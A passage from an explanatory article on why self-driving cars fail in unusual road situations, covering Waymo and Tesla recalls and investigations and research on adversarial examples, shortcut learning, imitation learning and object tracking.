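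Collisions with gates have not stopped entirely. In April 2025, four months after the update was complete, a Waymo car in Atlanta waited behind another car at a closed gate arm. The arm rose, the other car went through, and the Waymo car then collided with the arm. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10561* lists the speed as 5 mph. One collision is not enough to judge whether the update worked without knowing how many gates and chains the cars passed before and after it. Waymo has not published those numbers.

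### What NHTSA's investigation of Waymo found

Many of these collisions were part of a single federal investigation, PE24016. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) says the investigation opened on May 13, 2024, with 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes and none with injuries. Some of the other incidents, including cars driving in lanes meant for oncoming traffic, came from videos posted by the public. Within ten days NHTSA had added nine more reports, including the utility pole crash.

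NHTSA's remark about objects that a competent driver would avoid dates from these first weeks, before Waymo had supplied the data NHTSA had requested. It describes why NHTSA was concerned and is not a finding of the investigation.

By the end of the investigation, the count had risen to 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Much of the increase from 22 probably comes from a wider search. In June 2024 NHTSA had asked Waymo for every known incident since July 2021 in several broad categories, including any potentially damaging contact with a stationary object, any inappropriate reaction to a traffic control device and any probable breach of traffic law. A car that wrongly entered a coned-off area would have counted even if it touched nothing.

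NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after 14 months, and took no further action. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) attributes the closure to Waymo's two recalls, for the pole and for the barriers, and to the agency's own analysis of the data. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, summarised the outcome in its own words as "no systemic safety violations". By issuing two recalls for safety defects, Waymo acknowledged that its software had faults. The closure indicates that NHTSA was satisfied with how Waymo had dealt with them.

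### A flooded road that the car detected

Waymo's flood recall is the clearest evidence that better detection would not fix every failure. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio (TTNews), where the speed limit was 40 mph. The car detected water that it might not be able to get through, slowed down, and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

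The word "may" reflects a real difficulty, because cameras and lidar can often detect the water's surface but are poor at measuring its depth. A car with a detailed map could in principle estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water with the stored height of the road. Slowing down is a good response to a shallow puddle and gives the sensors more time. In deep water, slowing helps only if the car then stops at the edge, and this car had enough information to justify stopping.

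Waymo did not give a cause or explain why the defect affects only faster roads. Its planner may require stronger evidence before stopping on those roads, because a stationary car there could be hit from behind. If so, the threshold for a full stop was set too high to handle the flood, and setting it involves the same trade-off between missed hazards and needless stops that affects detectors.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if faster roads were at raised risk of flooding. This made another such encounter less likely but did not make the cars stop for floodwater. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter sent on May 11, lists the final remedy as still in development and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

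The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, more than eight times as many as the one for the towed truck. The increase reflects the growth of Waymo's fleet more than the severity of the fault, because a software defect is normally present in every car that runs the software. Other Waymo recalls concern freeway construction zones and school buses, where the car has to follow temporary or conditional rules as well as avoid objects.

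### Needless braking and poor visibility in Teslas

NHTSA's two main investigations of this kind at Tesla concern driver assistance, so a person was supposed to be watching the road. In February 2022 NHTSA began looking into needless braking in about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, having received 354 complaints in nine months. Owners said their cars braked suddenly at highway speed with assistance features on, sometimes several times in one drive and with nothing apparent in the way. At that stage NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries. Within a few months the number of complaints had grown to 758.

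Complaints are a poor measure of how often the fault occurs. Many drivers would press the accelerator and never report it, while news coverage of an investigation prompts others to complain. Still, hundreds of owners described the problem in similar terms, so it was not limited to a few cars.

NHTSA opened the second investigation in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It followed four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility, caused by sun glare, fog or airborne dust, with the system switched on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA examined whether the system could recognise when visibility was too poor for its cameras, and whether it then responded properly.

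NHTSA opened both cases as preliminary evaluations, the stage at which it decides whether a suspected defect deserves fuller study, so this did not establish a defect. Both cases predate Tesla's driverless Robotaxi service, but the question about visibility is more pressing for that service. A supervising driver dazzled by the sun can tell that something is wrong and slow down, whereas a driverless car that relies on cameras has to detect the loss of vision from the same impaired images.

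## Why do closed lanes, school buses and police officers cause trouble?

A school bus with its stop sign out, a row of cones along a freeway lane or a police officer with a raised hand can close a road that is physically open. The chains and poles that Waymo cars hit were solid, so a better detector or damage estimate might have prevented those collisions. At a closure like these, the space ahead may be empty, the stored map shows an ordinary lane, and the usual traffic rules allow the car to go. The only reason to stop is a small, temporary signal, which the car has to put ahead of the map and the rules.

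To obey such a signal, the software has to detect it, give it priority over any reason to move, and keep obeying it until something cancels it. Waymo's cars have failed at each of these steps since 2025.

### A feature meant to avoid blocking buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. Drivers must stop and stay stopped until the bus withdraws the signals. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm.

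NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report about this one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

In December, Waymo explained the fault in its filing for recall 25E084. Its software is designed to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to get out of the way. This helps around most buses but is dangerous around one that is loading children.

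These features had been in the software for some time before this problem appeared with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo gives no example, but suppose the new method predicted that a loading bus was about to pull away. A car waiting in front would seem to be in the bus's path. The car had noticed the bus and begun to yield, but the change to prediction gave it a mistaken reason to move.

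Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Between November 5 and 17, outside its normal release schedule, the company updated every affected car so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It dates the first known case to September 22, but Atlanta's schools have counted violations since May 2025, so some of those violations may have had another cause.

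### Did the school bus repair hold?

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had reviewed how often people pass buses illegally, so the company had some basis for a comparison, but it does not appear to have published the figures.

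Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November, roughly three months into the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report, although some of those cars may not have received the update yet. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school pickup and drop-off hours. Waymo refused because it considered the repair sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

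The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. Some reports from November 2026 still use the older figures of 19 and six. Austin's rate seems to have fallen from about six a month before the district's November letter to about two a month in the two months after it, but that period included the winter holiday, when few school buses run.

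At least one violation after the update had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on January 12. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car prompted a remote assistance agent to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent wrongly answered no. The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Correcting the priority rule could not have prevented this error. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo car.

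On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has fixed the defect. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". Most of the 23 incidents in Austin's January count apparently happened before that date, so NHTSA must be counting many others. The agency has kept its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the query's opening document.

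The fact that most of the violations came after the repair does not prove that it failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year had passed since the repair, and Waymo's fleet had grown. As with the repair for gates and chains, the missing figure is how often the cars met the hazard. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for its number of encounters with stopped school buses, but Waymo's answer does not appear to be public. The query still undermines Waymo's claim that the November update was enough, because the agency would have had little reason to open it if violations had nearly stopped.

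Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that is accurate, a later change may have worked better than the one in November. But the period includes the summer holiday, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

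The number of vehicles varies between these documents, mostly because the fleet was growing and each document counted a different group. NHTSA estimated 2,000 vehicles in October 2025. Waymo's figure of 3,067 in December came from its own records of which vehicles had run the faulty software. The recall query concerns the same recall but covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer. Waymo may have retired some cars, but neither the company nor NHTSA appears to have explained the difference.

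### Closed freeway lanes

In 2025, Waymo expanded freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Cones along a closed freeway lane usually stand far enough apart for a car to drive between them, and the lane behind them may be the emptiest on the road. A planner that selects paths mainly by free space may therefore choose the closed lane.

In recall 26E035, Waymo lists 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. Six were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. Those cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned work zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

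Waymo says that in the Bay Area cases the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards". The filing does not identify those hazards, but merging traffic could be one. If a truck is moving into the car's lane and braking hard might cause a rear-end collision, an empty lane behind cones could look like the safest choice. A human driver might use that lane in a real emergency, but would otherwise stay out because people may be working there.

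Elliot Slade, who was riding through a work zone with his fiancée in May, said the car sped up as the lanes merged, with construction signs around them and police in the distance. Police then chased the car, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it matches the defect described in the filing: cars could enter these zones and "drive at speed".

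After Phoenix and before the Bay Area incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. A list of planned closures helps when a highway agency has scheduled a ramp closure, but the car still has to recognise cones and judge how much they matter. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, after the seven cars had entered the coned-off lanes.

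In a second, more extensive repair, Waymo improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Slowing down is useful because the car can respond before it confirms the zone. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

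Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing for recall 26E086 on the enthusiast site AutoSpies. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. The summer update therefore left a substantial problem. It may still have helped, since Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by autumn, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring.

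Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances and said they caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the reported statement, Waymo does not explain how these circumstances differed from those in the spring, which makes the repair harder to judge. The cars may have met a new kind of closure, or they may have failed again at one the update should have covered.

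### A police traffic break and California's freeway ban

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the entries as separate occasions. In both accounts, three cars made the same kind of mistake, much as two Waymo cars had hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix.

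The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a police traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Officers usually do this so that crews can clear debris or a crash further on. The traffic break keeps the road ahead of the patrol cars empty, so a planner that treats them as merely slow vehicles may try to overtake.

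AutoSpies reports that the Waymo car briefly used the shoulder in its attempt, and that the police held it back. Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He did not need to know the manoeuvre's name or purpose to respond safely.

On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from running them on the state's freeways. It called Waymo's driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV saw the November incidents as part of a pattern, citing repeated entries into work zones, where the cars could endanger workers, and similar incidents going back to May.

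Waymo noted that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and said it was working with the DMV. It also suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continues to test cars on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. On November 19, Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of its system. It was still developing a remedy at the time. There were no reports by late November that the DMV had lifted the ban.

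### An officer hidden from view

On the same day, Waymo filed recall 26E087, which concerns police and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a crash on May 8, 2026. According to AutoSpies and The Straits Times, the car followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies gives the most detailed account, based on Waymo's filing.

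One of the officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection appeared clear to the software, so the car moved forward. Another vehicle emerged from behind a large obstruction, and the two collided.

The car recognised the officer and interpreted the hand signal correctly, which seems the hardest part. But once the officer disappeared from view, it acted as if the instruction had ended. A driver would normally take "stop" to apply until the officer signals again. The crossing traffic was also evidence that the instruction still applied, since officers stop one stream to let another through.

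Losing the officer's instruction was especially dangerous here because the large obstruction hid the other vehicle. The officer may have been able to see traffic that the car's sensors could not, so the signal was a better guide than the apparently empty road.

Making the car remember the instruction would fix this only if the software could also tell when the instruction has ended. A car that waits for a clear signal to go could wait indefinitely if the officer leaves, or waves it on while a bus blocks its view. A time limit would prevent this, but if the limit is too short, the car will move off while the officer still wants it to wait. The software therefore needs other evidence, such as the crossing traffic stopping and vehicles beside the car moving off.

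Waymo began installing its software fix in mid-September and finished on November 6, six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the timing of the recall partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should respond to people directing traffic. No results for the updated software are public, including for intersections where officers direct traffic because the lights are out.

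### The limits of repairing one situation at a time

Waymo argues that these failures are isolated, mainly by pointing to how often its cars get things right. In January, Peña said that they safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000 a week, a 36-week school year would include 108,000 encounters, and even 100 violations would be fewer than one per thousand. Waymo also describes the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology.

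That argument is reasonable for the average encounter but less convincing as a defence of the repairs, because a large fleet can have regular incidents even at a low failure rate. We also can't learn much about the risk at closed lanes from the number of encounters with school buses. If the cars rarely meet a lane closure, they could fail at a high rate there and still have very few incidents per freeway mile. The DMV had to consider what happened when the cars did meet a closure.

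A repair can work as intended and still leave many failures in the same situation. If five equally common faults caused cars to pass stopped school buses, eliminating one would prevent only a fifth of the violations. The school bus record fits this pattern, at least partly. Waymo corrected the feature that moved cars out of a bus's way, but a car in Austin later passed a bus because a remote agent gave a wrong answer. On freeways, better information about planned closures did not stop cars from driving between cones.

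Each new rule can also conflict with existing ones. A car should make way for emergency vehicles, stay out of closed lanes, obey police officers and avoid stopping where traffic may hit it from behind. At a freeway crash, all four may apply at once. Twenty such rules make 190 possible pairs, although many would never conflict. A conflict can also appear when nobody has added a rule, as in the August 2025 release, because a change in prediction can make an old rule apply at the wrong time.

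Repairing known faults is still useful because one update can correct the same mistake across the whole fleet. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, which may be the result of several such updates. But several repairs had failed to keep cars out of closed freeway lanes by the time California intervened. Broader measures, such as slowing down when the car may be in a work zone, should help with variations that engineers have not listed. They still depend on some clue that the road has changed, and Waymo's cars already had the work-zone measure when they entered closed lanes in the autumn.

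Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger at closed freeway lanes, but it makes some trips much longer and doesn't improve the software's ability to recognise closures. Before returning to freeways, Waymo could show that a new fix works by publishing how many closures its supervised test cars encounter and how often the specialist at the wheel has to intervene. A count of incidents alone would not show this, because it would fall during the ban even if the software did not improve.

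## Why do these systems fail where a person would not?

Companies usually explain a fault in only a sentence or two when they file a recall. Researchers can test their own models far more thoroughly, so most of the detailed evidence about brittleness comes from simulators and image classifiers. Together with the public record, this evidence points to six mechanisms. Rigid object categories, poor memory and conflicting priorities have contributed to failures on public roads, according to the NTSB or Waymo. Researchers have demonstrated two others, shortcuts and the side effects of learning by imitation, only in simulators, games and similar tests. The sixth is that many small changes can add up. The theory behind it comes from image classifiers, although altered signs have fooled a few cars on sale.

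### Many small changes can add up

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label. In the simplest case the score is linear, meaning the model multiplies each input number, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each input by only a small amount. The attacker can shift the score most by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one, because all the changes then push the score in the same direction. The total shift is the size of each change times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

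For example, suppose a model takes in an image as 10,000 inputs, with weights that average 0.01 in absolute size. If each input changes by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is barely visible, but a shift of 2 in the score may be enough to change the label from "stop sign" to something else. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights are about equally large, the typical shift would be about 0.02, a hundred times smaller.

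Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes fool neural networks mainly because the networks behave too linearly. Networks are not linear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear components because these are easier to train. The researchers first showed the effect on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where small changes to the images raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also found that training on random noise gave little protection. Networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of deliberately altered images, compared with about 18% for a network trained on such images.

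Dirt and sensor noise are closer to random changes than to a designed pattern, so this mechanism explains altered signs much better than it explains the chain in Tempe. It also applies to plainly visible stickers, because changing 200 of the 10,000 inputs by a full unit, at the same average weight, again shifts the score by 2.

The arithmetic does not explain why a network gives any weight to details that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that those details are useful. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards a network for accuracy, so it learns these fragile patterns along with sturdier ones such as ears and tails.

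"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with deliberately mislabeled images. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that an existing model mistook it for another class, then labeled it as that class. A picture that any person would call a cat might be labeled a dog. A new model trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would get 10%. Some of that accuracy could have come from traces of normal, visible features. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on visible features would misclassify ordinary images. The new model still reached 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

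The two explanations are compatible, since one describes how small changes accumulate and the other why a network is sensitive to them, but neither is complete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, so the linear account is at best an approximation. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial inputs may have other causes too. One candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has room to keep separate, so the features overlap and a change to one can disturb another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that it is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.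 According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training on attacked images makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to overlap. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial inputs as an open question.

Fragile features may also explain why altered stop signs fooled one of the four commercial cars in Wang's test, but the researchers could not inspect its software to check.

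### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training data but is not what makes the answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) examines the problem across several fields. Image classifiers, for instance, often rely on background or texture, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that they can label the same object differently in different surroundings. Unlike fragile features, which people cannot see, a shortcut can be something obvious, such as a row of cones.

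In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for shortcuts in a planner they had trained in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The simulator gives the planner the exact positions of surrounding objects, so poor perception cannot explain its mistakes. The planner learned to drive by copying a rule-based program, using about 500,000 samples of that program's driving.

The researchers changed one thing in a scene at a time and watched the planned path. In training, a construction site always blocked the car's own lane. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved, even though its own lane was clear. It also shifted its path when the site was beside the road. When they left the warning sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner drove at the sign. It had learned to swerve when cones were present, almost regardless of where they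 were.

In another test, the car had to wait for oncoming traffic before passing an obstacle. The researchers turned the car slightly, as if it had already begun to pull out. In all four scenes, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was turned about 10 to 15 degrees, although traffic was still coming. In the training data, the expert had pulled out only when the road was clear, so a turned car always meant a clear road.

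At the time, this planner had the best driving score of any learned planner on Bench2Drive, a standard set of short CARLA routes, so its high average score had not revealed the shortcuts. On long routes in a simulated town that the researchers had left out of its training, it scored 13.4, compared with 28.6 when the training included the town. Part of the drop may have occurred because the remaining data was less varied.

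End-to-end models also have a simpler shortcut. A car's current speed and direction predict its next movement very well, because most driving is a continuation of what the car is already doing. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes how common designs let the planning part of a network rely on this information and largely bypass the scene. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), models that receive only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions can achieve competitive scores. The main concern is that the scores are a poor measure of driving ability, since such a model cannot detect a chain or anything else.

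This mechanism could explain why a car keeps driving normally after something small and unusual changes the scene. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that some of their findings may be specific to CARLA, where construction sites all look similar. Driving companies have far more varied data and could run the same experiment by moving the cones in a simulated copy of a real scene, but none appears to have published results from such a test.

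### Fixed categories and cut-offs

A detector usually picks each object's label from a fixed list, and the system discards detections whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and a chain scores 0.52. The system adds the chain to its list of objects, and the car brakes. If the light then changes slightly and the score falls to 0.48, the system drops the chain from the list and the planner treats the road as empty, even though the evidence for the chain is almost as strong as before.

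If the scores are accurate probabilities, 0.52 and 0.48 both justify braking, since both are far above the threshold of about 2% in the earlier example. But a planner that receives only the objects above the cut-off gets no information about an object scored 0.48, just as it gets none about one scored 0.01. Trackers reduce the problem by keeping an object through a few missed detections, but they don't help if the score stays at 0.48.

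The fixed list causes a separate problem, because a classifier that has to divide 100% probability among known categories will give an unfamiliar object some familiar label, often with little confidence. Adding a category for unknown objects helps only if the rest of the software handles those objects sensibly. Uber's software had such a category, "other", but the Tempe crash still happened.

Some objects are missing from the planner's input. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their planner repeatedly drove along roadside fences when oncoming vehicles edged into its lane. The expert had left room for the fences, but the planner's input did not include them, and its map was too coarse to show them. Adding every small object would have required much more computation, because the computation in this type of network grows with the square of the number of objects.

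The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash is strong evidence that rigid categories can cause a failure on a public road. The evidence about cut-offs is weaker. The strongest example is Waymo's collision with a utility pole in Phoenix, where a low damage score apparently led the planner to disregard a solid object, but the company published neither the score nor the rule that used it. Some of the 16 collisions with chains and gates may have involved a confidence score just below a cut-off, but that is an inference from how detectors work.

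### Learning by imitation

Many driving models learn by imitation, copying what an expert did in recorded situations. The simplest method treats each moment as a separate example, but on the road the model's own steering determines what it encounters next. A small drift towards the kerb produces a view that is rare in recordings of good drivers, so the model is more likely to make another mistake.

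Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how mistakes can accumulate when a model learns to imitate an expert. Let *ε* be the probability of a mistake at each decision, measured in situations that the expert encountered, and let *T* be the number of decisions in a drive. The chance of at least one mistake is roughly *T* × *ε* when that product is small. After the first mistake, the model may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive, which could be nearly *T* more decisions. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow to about *T*² × *ε*.

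Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Over ten seconds, or 100 decisions, the upper limit on the expected number of mistakes is 100² × 0.0001 = 1. Over 20 seconds it is 4, because doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit. If each mistake had no effect on later ones, the expected numbers would be only 0.01 and 0.02.

This is a worst case, and a car that can get back on course will do much better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed letting the model drive, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and adding the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover quickly from the model's mistakes, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

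Later theoretical results are mixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain copying can also keep error growth proportional, given a suitable measure of error in training and a model capable of representing the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) found that errors can grow exponentially when actions vary smoothly, as steering does, even in systems that look harmless, but that plain copying avoids this if the demonstrations are varied enough. It is hard to say which assumptions fit a real car, but variety in the demonstrations clearly matters. The planner in *PlanT 2.0* had learned from an expert that always changed lanes in much the same way. When the researchers placed the car unusually close to an obstacle, the planner did not turn more sharply, so its planned path ran into the obstacle. Its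 training data also contained no collisions, and after hitting something it often kept accelerating.

Copying can also teach a model the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the model drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. A model that cannot see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake when there is a pedestrian in the road.

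Experiments show the same pattern. de Haan and colleagues cite a test in a realistic video game that compared two models, only one of which received the car's recent path. That model was better at predicting the expert's actions in recorded data, but it averaged about 6.5 collisions when it drove, against 3.4 for the other. The results varied widely, so the exact ratio is unreliable. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of the problem, in which a model learns to repeat its previous action. This works for most of a drive but fails when the car has to start braking.

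Leaving out the misleading information can also cause problems. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not give their planner the car's current speed, because it drove worse when it had that information. Without it, the planner seemed to infer the car's speed from the speed limit. On roads with higher limits, it planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian, as if the car needed more room to brake.

No recall or crash investigation appears to have traced a robotaxi's failure to imitation learning. Waymo and Zoox also check a proposed path separately before the car follows it, which could catch some of these errors.

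### Losing track of what is out of sight

A driver who sees a pedestrian disappear behind a van normally assumes that the pedestrian is still there. Software does this only if it stores a record of the pedestrian and has a rule for how long to keep it. Apollo is set to drop an object after six missed detections in a row, which takes 0.6 seconds at ten detections a second. A 12 m truck passing at 5 m per second hides a point behind it for 2.4 seconds, so a car with no other form of memory would lose track of a police officer behind the truck well before it had gone by.

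Keeping everything longer creates other errors. A false detection would stay on the list and could make the car brake for no reason. The stored position of a moving object also becomes less reliable. Someone walking at 1.5 m per second could be anywhere within 3.6 m of their stored position after those 2.4 seconds. A stop sign stays put, and an officer's order to stop holds until the officer cancels it, so the right storage time depends on what the car has lost sight of. Cruise's collision with the bus shows the danger of trusting an old prediction for too long. The video-game test showed that access to the past can also make learned planners drive worse.

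Training in simulation can make matters worse. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the expert programs used in the CARLA simulator react to road users that the learning model's sensors cannot detect. The model then receives examples of braking for no visible reason. It may ignore them or link the braking to something irrelevant in the scene. Restricting the expert to what the sensors could plausibly detect, together with other changes, produced the best results in CARLA at the time.

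The NTSB documented in detail a serious memory failure in Uber's software, which erased a pedestrian's past positions each time it changed her category. Only a short public description is available for Waymo's officer recall. The software may have deleted the officer from its list of objects, which a better tracker would fix. Or it may have kept the officer but lost the instruction, which a better tracker would not fix.

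### Reasonable priorities that conflict

A planner commonly compares paths by giving each one penalties for collision risk, broken traffic rules, discomfort and delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 5 for entering a coned-off lane and 4 for staying behind a merging truck. The car stays in its lane. If a small change in the truck's predicted path raises the penalty for staying to 6, the car drives between the cones. Each penalty may be sensible on its own, but their relative size causes the failure.

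Waymo's school bus recall is the best-documented case in public service, and the company's filing on freeway construction zones mentions a similar conflict as a possible cause. Neither filing explains how the planner weighs its priorities, so the example with points shows only one way such a failure could arise.

An alternative is a strict ranking. Yu and colleagues describe a traffic officer who signals a car to stop at a green light. They propose that the officer should outrank the traffic light, and the light should outrank the map. A ranking like this prevents several minor reasons from together outweighing a major one. But it needs exceptions, for instance when an officer waves the car on and a child runs into the road. It also makes some perception errors more serious. If the software mistakes a construction worker's casual wave for an officer's signal, the wave now overrides a red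 light.

### Errors of vision and errors of interpretation

Yu and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to automated driving is shifting from perception to reasoning, by which they mean working out what a scene implies and which rule applies. The officer at the green light is one of their examples. Another is a ball that rolls into the road, which should make a car slow down in case a child follows.

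The public record partly supports them, since Waymo's cars had detected the utility pole, the floodwater and the officer, and Cruise's car had detected the bus.

However, the survey has little evidence from cars on the road. For Waymo and Cruise, it relies on a 2020 analysis by other researchers, and both companies' software changed greatly after that. The survey also proposes putting language models at the centre of driving systems, which is more attractive if reasoning is the main weakness. It acknowledges that perception is not solved, and several public cases support this. Waymo's cars failed to recognise signs for a closed ramp in Phoenix, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns cameras in glare, fog and dust. Waymo has not said whether its cars detected the chains they hit.

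Errors of perception and judgement are often hard to separate. Uber's software made a perception error when it mislabelled the pedestrian in Tempe, but the error caused harm because it led the software to predict her path wrongly. Better sensing can also make up for weak judgement. A car that could measure the depth of floodwater would need much less reasoning to decide whether to stop.

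## Do human drivers really handle these inputs well?

Calling a failure brittle assumes a competent driver would have handled the scene easily. Vision researchers have tested part of that assumption by showing people and networks the same difficult pictures. These tests measure what people can do when rested and paying attention, while road statistics also include drivers who are drunk, in a hurry or looking at a phone.

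### Distorted photographs

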